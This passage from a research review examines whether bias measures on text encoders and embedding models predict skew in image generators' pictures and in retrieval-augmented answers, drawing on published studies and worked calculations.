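The shares differ in the direction the embeddings predict. The difference between nurses and philosophers is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.02), but neither share on its own differs significantly from one half (p ≈ 0.06 and 0.25). The reviewers also discarded 61 of the 170 nurse pictures, and the result could change if most of those showed men. More fundamentally, the team trained only one generator, so the difference could be an accident of that training run. Swapping the vectors for "nurse" and "philosopher" and training again would test this, because the skew should reverse if the embeddings cause it.

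Even at face value, the experiment's effect is small compared with the skew in public generators. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) reports that all of Stable Diffusion's pictures of flight attendants appeared to show women, although women are only a slight majority of American flight attendants. The experiment suggests that biased embeddings can cause some skew without any contribution from the training pictures, but it doesn't show that they cause most of it.

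Kuchlous, Li and Wang also made one of the few direct comparisons with a public generator. For 146 professions, they calculated whether CLIP's embedding of the profession was closer to the version with "man" or "woman" added, and compared this with the share of men in pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1. They describe the correlation as mild. They used CLIP to label the pictures, which could strengthen the correlation if the labelling model has the same stereotypes as the encoder.

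### Two correlations with the training data

Girrbach and colleagues found much larger correlations when they compared CLIP's association scores for social categories with the share of women in matching pictures from LAION-400M, the smaller LAION set. The correlation was 0.75, 0.80 or 0.84, depending on which test photographs they used.

The team also generated pictures of the categories with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, using prompts such as "A picture of a sailor". They kept only pictures that showed exactly one person of clear gender, stopping at 100 such pictures or 500 attempts. With both versions, the share of women in the pictures correlated at 0.80 with the share in LAION.

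It would be easy to conclude that CLIP's scores must also predict Stable Diffusion's pictures, but two strong correlations with a third quantity don't guarantee this. If the data correlate with the CLIP scores at r₁ and with the pictures at r₂, the correlation between the scores and the pictures can be anything within

r₁ × r₂ ± √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)]

If both correlations are 0.80, this is 0.64 ± 0.36, a range of 0.28 to 1.00. If CLIP's correlation is instead 0.75 or 0.84, the lower limit becomes 0.20 or 0.35, respectively, and the upper limit remains almost 1.

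The middle value, 0.64, is the correlation expected if the scores and the pictures were related only through the gender shares in the data. A correlation of 0.28 would mean that wherever CLIP leaned more towards women than the data suggested, Stable Diffusion leaned more towards men. That seems unlikely but is consistent with the published figures.

Girrbach and colleagues compare each model with the data, so they don't report a figure that relates the two models directly. Anyone could calculate it, because they released the 742,000 generated pictures and the CLIP models are public. The calculation should use OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4. The paper's main CLIP results are for a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, whereas OpenAI's model was trained on a different collection of 400 million image-text pairs.

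The direct correlation r would also need an adjustment for the shared data. With both known correlations at 0.80, the remaining link between the scores and the pictures is

(r − 0.64) / 0.36

If r were 0.80, the correlation left after adjusting for the gender shares in the data would be 0.44, so CLIP's score would still help predict the pictures. If r were 0.64, CLIP's score would add nothing. The adjustment can't fully separate CLIP's influence from the data's, because the LAION-400M team used CLIP to decide which picture-caption pairs to keep.

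Even with a correlation of 0.80, the data doesn't reliably predict which gender will dominate the pictures. Stable Diffusion tends to push moderate gender shares towards all men or all women, but it still produces mostly men for many categories in which women are the majority in the data. For crime words and personality traits, which don't name social roles and which the team tested only in CLIP, the correlation with the data was positive but low.

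### Facial impressions in CLIP and in generated faces

Image generators determine more about a person's appearance than gender. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) tested 43 CLIP models on the impressions people form from a face, such as whether someone looks happy, attractive or trustworthy. They used 1,004 artificial faces that people had rated on 34 attributes. For each attribute, they subtracted a face's similarity to one caption, such as "a photo of someone who is shy", from its similarity to the opposite caption, and correlated the differences with the human ratings.

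CLIP matched human ratings more closely for attributes on which people agreed more with one another (the correlation was 0.72 to 0.76). The match also depended on the amount of training data. For trustworthiness, the average correlation with human ratings rose from −0.06 in models trained on 80 million image-text pairs to 0.04 with 400 million and 0.36 with 2 billion.

The team then tested three generators that use CLIP as a text encoder. For each attribute, they generated 25 pictures from a prompt such as "a realistic portrait photo of someone who is trustworthy" and 25 from the opposite prompt. A model trained on the human ratings sorted the pictures into the two groups. The table compares the nine CLIP models trained on 2 billion pairs with the generators. The generators' F1 scores measure how well the sorting matched the prompts.

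| Attribute | CLIP's correlation with people | Stable Diffusion 1.5 (F1) | Stable Diffusion 2 (F1) | SDXL-Turbo (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Hair colour | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Attractive | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| Trustworthy | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Well-groomed | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

CLIP's results predict the generators' results poorly. Across all 34 attributes, the published averages give rank correlations between CLIP's results and the generators' F1 scores of about 0.48 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 0.26 for Stable Diffusion 2 and 0.38 for SDXL-Turbo. Wolfe and colleagues report that agreement among people correlates with the same F1 scores at 0.50, 0.32 and 0.60, so it predicts them at least as well as CLIP's results do.

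Attractiveness has the highest score in SDXL-Turbo. The team suggests this is because developers often train generators further to suit users' tastes. A test of the text encoder would not detect the effects of this training.

The low correlations may partly reflect weak measurements. Labeling every picture positive would give an F1 of 0.67, and half of Stable Diffusion 2's scores are between 0.65 and 0.70, so many of them may tell us little. The CLIP figures are also averages over nine models, not results for the encoders inside these generators. Both columns measure similarity to human impressions, not unequal treatment of social groups. When the team did compare groups, SDXL-Turbo's pictures of White people looked more dominant (d = 1.75), electable (1.00) and attractive (0.95) than its pictures of Black people, but the team didn't run a matching test on the model's text encoders.

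### Changing the embedding or the noise

An experiment can show more about causes than a correlation. If a prompt's embedding determines who appears, removing the bias from the embedding should change the pictures. *Latent Directions* (López Olmos, Neophytou and colleagues, 2024) compares a new method with an existing one that removes biased directions from the text embeddings before they reach the U-Net.

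Their own method changes the random noise that the picture starts from, not the embeddings. For gender, they generated 50 pictures of men and 50 of women and saved the half-finished versions. They trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets, which gave a direction from "man" to "woman". They then added this direction to the starting noise for a neutral prompt.

The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the share of pictures with the intended attribute. The changes were meant to produce more women among doctors and firefighters, more men among cleaners, and darker skin for "a man" and "a woman".

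| What changed | Generator | Doctor | Firefighter | Cleaner | Skin, man | Skin, woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt embedding | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 14 | 6 | 1 | 91 | 90 |
| Starting noise | Stable Diffusion XL | 52 | 8 | 9 | 87 | 78 |
| Both | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 29 | 4 | 22 | 94 | 100 |

Changing the embeddings had a large effect on skin tone and a small one on gender within occupations. The method may have removed only part of the gender information, or the U-Net may have learned what a firefighter usually looks like independently of the embeddings. The skin-tone results show that the embedding can strongly influence who is depicted, but the 90-point shift replaced mostly light-skinned people with mostly dark-skinned people rather than producing a balance.

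The second row matters more for predicting who appears. Changing the noise raised the share of women among Stable Diffusion XL's doctors from 0 to 52 percent. The prompt and its embedding stayed the same, so an association test on the text encoder would give the same score before and after. Ordinary users don't alter the noise in this way, so the experiment shows that such a shift is possible, but doesn't measure how much generators vary in practice.

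The smallest numbers in the table may come from labelling errors, because the team used CLIP to identify gender and race. *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checked CLIP against human annotators on 1,000 generated pictures and found that it was right about sex in 87.2 percent and about race in 71.4 percent.

### When CLIP grades the pictures

CLIP can also affect who appears by influencing which generators developers prefer. CLIPScore, a common measure of how well a picture matches its prompt, is based on the cosine similarity between their CLIP embeddings. Developers average it over many pictures to compare generators. If pictures of men score higher for "doctor", a generator that draws only men gets a higher average than one that also draws women.

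In *Bias Begets Bias*, CLIP favoured photographs of men for "doctor" and photographs of women for "nurse". At the average similarities reported there, a generator that drew equal numbers of men and women would score 0.790 for "doctor" and 0.803 for "nurse". One that drew only male doctors and only female nurses would score 0.800 and 0.833, which is 1.3 and 3.8 percent higher. (The paper puts the advantage at over 5 percent, which is about what these two figures add up to.)

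These differences are small, but so are many differences between competing generators. A developer who chose the generator with the higher score could pick the more stereotyped one without considering gender. If a generator improved by drawing more female doctors, its score would fall and it would appear to follow its prompts less well.

Kuchlous, Li and Wang give conditions that limit how much a generator's gender mix can affect its score. Suppose pictures of male and female doctors actually match a prompt for a doctor equally well, and the scoring method's average error is at most α for each gender. Then two generators that differ only in their gender mix can differ in score by at most 2α.

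A simple remedy is to compare each picture with both "male doctor" and "female doctor" and keep the higher score. In tests, the average score then stayed nearly constant whatever the gender mix. Averaging the picture embeddings before comparing them with the prompt didn't help. The remedy requires someone to list the relevant groups in advance, and it can still favour one group if CLIP matches that group's pictures to their label more closely than it matches other groups' pictures to theirs.

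### Generators in 2026

Recent audits still find strong skews. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion, from 1.5 to 3 Medium. Men appeared in 76.4 percent of the pictures, and in 57.6 percent even for occupations historically associated with women. The second figure is surprising given the earlier result for flight attendants. The average may hide large differences between occupations, or the automatic classifier may have labelled some women as men. A small comparison suggested that OpenAI's GPT-image-1 is slightly less biased.

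*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used prompts containing places, occupations and surnames, and compared the race of the people in the images with population data. Google's Imagen 4 Fast over-represented white people more than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell did, and its skin tones were lighter and more uniform.

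Image generators now rely less on CLIP. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux Schnell combine it with T5, a language model trained only on text, so an association test on CLIP covers only part of the text encoding they use. The encoders aren't public for Imagen 4 or for the commercial generators from Google and OpenAI that *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* compared. Google's generated mostly women and OpenAI's mostly men, while about 96 percent of the people in both sets of pictures looked white. Without access to the encoders, outsiders can't tell whether the opposite gender defaults come from the embeddings, the training pictures or later adjustments.

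Older open generators allow a cleaner comparison. Luo and colleagues scored eight of them on how closely the sex, race and age of the people depicted matched population and workforce statistics, where 100 is a perfect match. Stable Diffusion XL, three faster versions of it and Playground 2.5 all use the same pair of CLIP text encoders. The scores of these five ranged from 84.8 to 89.3, which covers about two-thirds of the range for all eight (82.4 to 89.3). Sampling error is unlikely to explain this spread, because using one picture per prompt instead of eight changed the results by less than 1 percent.

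PixArt-Σ, the only one of the eight models that uses T5 without CLIP, had the lowest score. All of its pictures of "an attractive person" showed white people. A model can therefore be strongly skewed without using CLIP. The comparison doesn't show that T5 is more biased than CLIP, though, because PixArt-Σ also differs from the others in its training pictures.

These scores combine sex, race and age, so they can't show whether an encoder's gender associations predict which occupations a generator draws as male or female. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) includes images that could help. They come from 27 generators, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2 and Midjourney v8, and cover eight occupations from doctor to retail worker, with some prompts that don't specify the person's sex. For the open generators, a researcher could score each occupation's gender association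 with the generator's own text encoder and compare that score with the share of women the generator draws for that occupation. Eight occupations is a small sample for any one generator, but the same pattern across a dozen generators would be hard to dismiss.

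## From text embedding models to answers written with retrieved documents

In an image generator, the network that draws the picture works directly from the text encoder's vectors. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the language model that writes the answer receives the text of the documents that the embedding model selected, not vectors. Researchers can therefore count whom those documents describe and whom the answers name. In most experiments so far, the two counts follow each other closely. Nobody seems to have tested whether association scores also predict the answers.

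### How a document reaches the answer

A basic RAG system works in four steps:

1. The embedding model converts every document in a collection into a vector, usually long before anyone asks a question.
2. When a question arrives, the same model embeds it.
3. The system ranks the documents by cosine similarity to the question and keeps the first few.
4. It adds the text of these documents to the prompt, and a language model writes the answer.

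The embedding model affects the answer through the ranking in step 3. *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (Kim, Springer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the question "Who is a famous singer?" An embedding model biased towards men may rank a document about Michael Jackson first, while a collection with more material on women makes one about Whitney Houston more likely. The language model may then name the singer in the document or one it knows from training, so its own bias also affects the answer.

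The cutoff in step 3 makes it hard to judge from a similarity score alone how much a bias matters. A gender difference of 0.001 in similarity decides which of two equally relevant documents comes first, but a difference of 0.05 may change nothing if one document is far more relevant than the other.

### Nine models and about 60 professions

Rakivnenko and colleagues compared nine text embedding models from companies and universities. For each profession, they subtracted its similarity to "man" from its similarity to "woman", did the same with "boy" and "girl", and used the raw differences as scores.

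Results were most consistent across models for the most stereotyped jobs. In most models, "nurse" and "homemaker" were closer to the female words, and leadership jobs such as "captain" and "manager" were closer to the male ones. But "CEO" was closer to the female words in OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 and Meta's Llama 2, and "sheriff" was among the most female professions in a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Changing the gender words could also reverse a result. In Cohere's model, "lawyer" and "accountant" were closer to "girl" than to "boy" but closer to "man" than to "woman".

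The sizes of the scores differed even more. They ran from about −0.02 to 0.02 in Voyage AI's model and from about −0.2 to 0.5 in the msmarco-distilbert model. Similarities span a wider range in some models than in others, so this difference doesn't show that msmarco-distilbert is many times more biased.

Llama 2 placed every profession closer to the female words, with "construction worker" among the highest scores. This is probably because "woman" and "girl" have higher similarities to almost everything in this model, not just professions. Subtracting each model's average score before comparing professions would remove such an offset.

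### Nineteen models and a small search

*On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection* (Uriot, 2024) tested 19 models for associations between gender and occupation, age and character, and wealth and ethnicity. For gender, Uriot embedded sentences about people in 48 occupations and checked whether each was closer on average to 20 female words or 20 male words. The score is the share of occupations that were closer to the words for their stereotypical gender, so chance would produce 0.5.

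The eight models that ranked highest on a standard benchmark of embedding quality scored between 0.94 and 0.98. Across models, bias correlated with benchmark rank at 0.77. Uriot concludes that better models pick up more of the associations in their training text, including stereotypes.

However, a low score does not necessarily mean that a weaker model lacks stereotypes. Four models scored 0.38, which is what a model gets if it places every occupation closer to the female words, because 18 of the 48 occupations (0.375) are stereotypically female. These four models placed every occupation closer to the female words even when the text added "This person is a man." They have the same kind of offset as Llama 2.

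Uriot also measured bias by projecting the occupations onto a gender direction and correlating the result with ratings from ten volunteers. The two measures correlated at 0.82 across models. Because both use the same gender words and occupations, this is weaker evidence of convergent validity than a correlation between two independently designed tests would be.

Adding the context "This person is a woman" moved nearly all occupations towards the female words, as it should. Adding "This person's gender is unknown" should have brought the share down to about 0.5, but it didn't for any model. In many cases it moved the occupations too far towards the female words.

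To see how this affects retrieval, Uriot ran one small search with the model UAE-Large-V1. The collection held five statements about military officers, each in a female, a male and a neutral version, plus five unrelated sentences. The query was for information about high-ranking army personnel. For all five statements, the male version ranked above the female one.

How much a user would notice depends on how many results are shown. The first seven results in Uriot's published ranking include three male versions and one female version, while the first ten include three of each. When the query added that the person's gender was not known, the female versions were closest to it, which matches the overshoot in the association test. The match is encouraging for association scores, but a test of one model on one topic can't show whether models with higher scores also produce more skewed rankings.

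Uriot's remedy is to search twice. The system retrieves the ten best results for a query about a woman, then repeats the search for a man and keeps every result down to the lowest-ranked of those ten. In the example, this recovered all 15 relevant sentences and no unrelated ones. The remedy works only for a bias the developer already knows about.

### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Newer models still show gender associations. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, 2026) used 12 language models to measure the gender associations of about 100,000 English words and phrases. In all 12, more abstract terms leaned more towards men, but the strength of this pattern varied, with correlations between masculinity and concreteness ranging from −0.07 to −0.23.

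Several audits concern recruitment, where companies use embeddings to match people with jobs. *Unified Work Embeddings* (2025) found that training a model for this purpose left its gender-occupation associations about as strong as before on one test and made them stronger on another.

*Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) compared six models using 99,000 short biographies. It measured the average similarity between men's and women's biographies within a profession, and lower similarity counted as more bias. The average was 0.78 for E5-Base, 0.76 after fine-tuning on a yes-or-no relevance task, and 0.60 after fine-tuning to imitate the original E5-Base's outputs. The model trained to imitate E5-Base also showed significant bias for professions on a second test, which compares stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences.

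The agreement is only partial. On the second test's race items, the imitating model showed no bias, while the original E5-Base did. The drop from 0.78 to 0.60 also sometimes reversed when Yadav centred the vectors or removed their dominant directions. The fine-tuning may have made all biographies less similar to one another, regardless of gender. Comparing men's biographies with other men's would show whether that happened. Yadav did not measure rankings and names a ranking audit as the next step.

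Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, found a similar problem in WEAT itself. In many models the vectors crowd into a narrow region. In GPT-2, randomly chosen vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0.997. Ono and colleagues spread the vectors out evenly and reran ten standard tests on seven models. More than 30 percent of the 70 results gained or lost significance. A ranking of models by WEAT score could therefore depend on whether the vectors were spread out first, which most audits don't mention.

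In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) ran association tests and a test of behaviour. They wrote 20 job advertisements with words like "competitive" and 20 with words like "supportive". Two recent embedding models, from the Gemma and Qwen families, placed the competitive advertisements closer to male words, with effect sizes from 1.01 to 1.45. Six language models acting as recruiters also gave female candidates lower scores for the competitive jobs than for the supportive ones (6.72 against 7.53 out of 10), but men's scores did not differ significantly.

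The embedding models' association scores and the recruiters' scores match less well in detail than overall. In the Gemma embedding model, job titles had a larger effect size than full descriptions (1.42 against 1.01), but with the recruiters, the description alone lowered women's scores and the title alone had no significant effect. Kitahara and Yamaguchi call the association scores indirect evidence because the embedding models were not the ones acting as recruiters. They also cite a 2024 audit by Wilson and Caliskan that did measure retrieval, in which embedding-based résumé searches favoured White-associated names in 85 percent of comparisons.

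### Changing the embedding model's bias on purpose

Kim and colleagues defined an embedding model's bias by what it retrieves. For each question, a language model judged whether the top-ranked document gave information about a woman and whether it gave information about a man. The score is

E = average over all questions of (1 if a woman appears, otherwise 0) − (1 if a man appears, otherwise 0)

The score is 1 if every top document is about women only and −1 if every one is about men only. A document that mentions both or neither counts as 0. Kim and colleagues applied the same formula to the answers, with a retrieved document (R) and without one (L). For politics, positive scores mean conservative and negative scores mean liberal.

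Each of the 145 gender questions asked for a public figure, such as a record-breaking athlete, and had both male and female correct answers. Each of the 200 political questions offered a choice between a liberal and a conservative statement. The documents for the gender questions came from Wikipedia, and those for the political questions came from news, social media and political newsletters.

The starting point was GTE-base, a small open embedding model that scored −0.25 for gender and −0.43 for politics. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned 120 versions of it, half to favour documents about women and half to favour conservative ones, by varying amounts. For each topic they picked 20 versions that covered the whole range of bias and connected each to six language models: three sizes of Llama 3.1, two of Gemma 2, and Mistral 7B. They described the results with a straight line,

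R = s × E + L + ε

where s is the language model's sensitivity to the retrieved document, and ε covers other effects of adding a document, such as its quality or relevance.

The line fitted all six language models. All six were highly sensitive to the choice of embedding model on gender. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because developers train language models to avoid stereotypes about pronouns and occupations, but not to balance the famous people they name. Sensitivity on politics varied widely between models. Because the researchers changed only the embedding model, the results are evidence that it caused the differences in the answers.

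### Does a neutral embedding model give neutral answers?

Usually not for gender. Take the largest Llama, with 405 billion parameters. With the original GTE-base (E = −0.25), its answers scored −0.64. Kim and colleagues report that the answers reached balance when E was 0.32. A line through these two points has a slope of

s = 0.64 / (0.32 + 0.25) ≈ 1.12

and at E = 0 it gives

R = −0.64 + 1.12 × 0.25 ≈ −0.36

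If each answer names one person, a score of −0.36 means that 32 percent are women, up from 18 percent with GTE-base. A neutral embedding model would remove a little under half of the skew. Removing all of it requires retrieved documents that lean clearly towards women.

The slope is slightly above 1, so the answers change more than the documents do. This may be because a document about nobody in particular counts as 0, while the answer still has to name someone.

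The table repeats this calculation for four of the language models. Kim and colleagues did not measure the values in the column for a neutral embedding model, which are estimated from two published points per row.

| Topic and language model | No document | With GTE-base | Neutral embedding model (estimate) | E at which answers balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, Llama 8B | −0.52 | −0.62 | −0.37 | 0.38 |
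| Gender, Llama 70B | −0.61 | −0.56 | −0.32 | 0.34 |
| Gender, Llama 405B | −0.57 | −0.64 | −0.36 | 0.32 |
| Gender, Gemma 27B | −0.51 | −0.52 | −0.31 | 0.38 |
| Politics, Llama 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | −0.24 | 0.40 |
| Politics, Llama 70B | −0.89 | −0.50 | −0.10 | 0.11 |
| Politics, Llama 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| Politics, Gemma 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.22 |

Without documents, the largest Llama leaned strongly liberal on politics, but neutral documents would bring it close to neutral. The documents had almost no effect on Gemma 27B. The same embedding model can therefore have a large effect in one product and very little in another, and testing the embedding model alone can't show which to expect.

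Kim and colleagues found similar lines with another embedding model, E5-base-v2, and other document collections. When they changed the gender balance of a collection of 352 documents, the answers changed in proportion, except with a very heavily fine-tuned embedding model.

One of their side experiments comes close to an association measure. They left GTE-base unchanged but strengthened the part of each question's vector that points in the direction of the word "female". The system retrieved more documents about women, and the answers shifted toward women too. Distances to a gender word can therefore influence whom an answer names. But changing a vector this way doesn't show that existing differences in that direction predict anything. The method also damaged ordinary search, lowering a standard quality score from 0.526 to about 0.42, whereas the fine-tuned models that balanced the gender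 answers stayed between 0.519 and 0.528.

### The document at each rank

Most RAG systems retrieve several documents. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extended the line to two, three or five documents by giving each rank its own weight:

R = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + L + ε

E₁ is the average lean of the documents placed first, E₂ is the average lean of those placed second, and so on. With invented weights of 0.6 and 0.3 and no other lean, putting a man's biography first and a woman's second gives −0.3, and swapping them gives 0.3. A simple count would not show this difference, because both orders contain one biography of each.

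Zhao and colleagues split the documents into two groups, such as biographies of men and of women, and filled each rank by drawing from one group or the other with a chosen probability. They ran every combination on a grid of settings with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to choose between two people, such as Plato and Susanne Langer when asked for an influential philosopher, or between two political statements. They then fitted the weights on four-fifths of the combinations and predicted the results for the rest.

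The predictions mostly fit the answers very well. For politics, they explained 90 to 99 percent of the variation in the answers. For gender with two documents, they explained about 99 percent for all four models. The exception was Gemma on gender with five documents, where they explained 40 percent. Gemma often refused to answer these questions, which may explain the poor fit.

The weights differed between language models. On gender, Llama relied most on the first documents and Qwen more on the later ones. Each document mattered less as the number of documents grew, and with five documents a few weights were negative. An auditor who looks only at the top result will therefore understand some systems better than others.

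Zhao and colleagues also measured ordinary retrieval, without controlling the ranks. On the gender questions, Llama scored −0.07 without documents and −0.80 with one. The collection of historical biographies leaned towards men (−0.49), the top-ranked documents leaned further (−0.80), and Llama's answers matched them. On politics, where the collection was balanced, one document reduced Llama's liberal lean from −0.72 to −0.30.

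Mistral scored 0 for gender bias without documents, but only because it refused every question. With one document, it refused fewer than 1 percent of questions and scored −0.78. A bias score near zero therefore means little without the refusal rate.

These opposite effects help explain why other studies seem to conflict. Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, found that retrieval reduced bias across more than 13 bias types. In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025), stereotyped documents raised GPT-3.5's bias score for nationality from 17.8 to 24.1 on ambiguous questions, although the documents didn't cover nationality. Retrieval can therefore reduce or increase bias, and documents can apparently affect stereotypes about groups they don't discuss, an effect that counting only the men and women in them would miss.

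### What an association score would have to predict

There is evidence that counts of what a RAG system retrieves predict its answers. Word associations and text reconstructed from embeddings don't have comparable support. Association scores did correlate with the results of CLIP photograph searches, but no language model used those results to write answers.

A score from the embedding model alone may not predict the gender bias in what the model retrieves. An association test with a fixed word list would give GTE-base a single score, but its measured retrieval bias differed across three sets of documents. It was −0.25 on Wikipedia passages, −0.80 on Zhao and colleagues' biographies, and −0.52 on a test collection that Kim and colleagues built with two documents about women and two about men for each question. The questions also differed across the three sets.

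A fair test would therefore keep the questions, documents and language model fixed and change only the embedding model. Uriot's 19 models would be a reasonable set. For each one, a researcher would compute an association score, count the men and women in the retrieved documents, and count those in the answers. A correlation across 19 models would be statistically significant above about 0.46, compared with 0.67 for the nine models that Rakivnenko and colleagues tested.

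The 20 versions of GTE-base that Kim and colleagues tested for gender would be quicker to score, but a high correlation among them would be weaker evidence. Fine-tuning that makes a model retrieve documents about women may also change its word associations, but retrieval bias and word associations might not be correlated in models whose bias arose naturally. The same doubt applied to Katô and Miyao's matched words.

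A researcher could also compare individual questions, which requires only one embedding model. Each of the 145 gender questions would get a score, its similarity to female words minus its similarity to male words, and the researcher would check whether questions closer to the male words retrieve more documents about men. This comparison needs a control for the collection, because if Wikipedia has far more pages about male physicists than female ones, a question about physicists will tend to retrieve a page about a man even with an unbiased embedding model. The score would have to predict the retrieved gender better than the number of relevant pages about men and women does.
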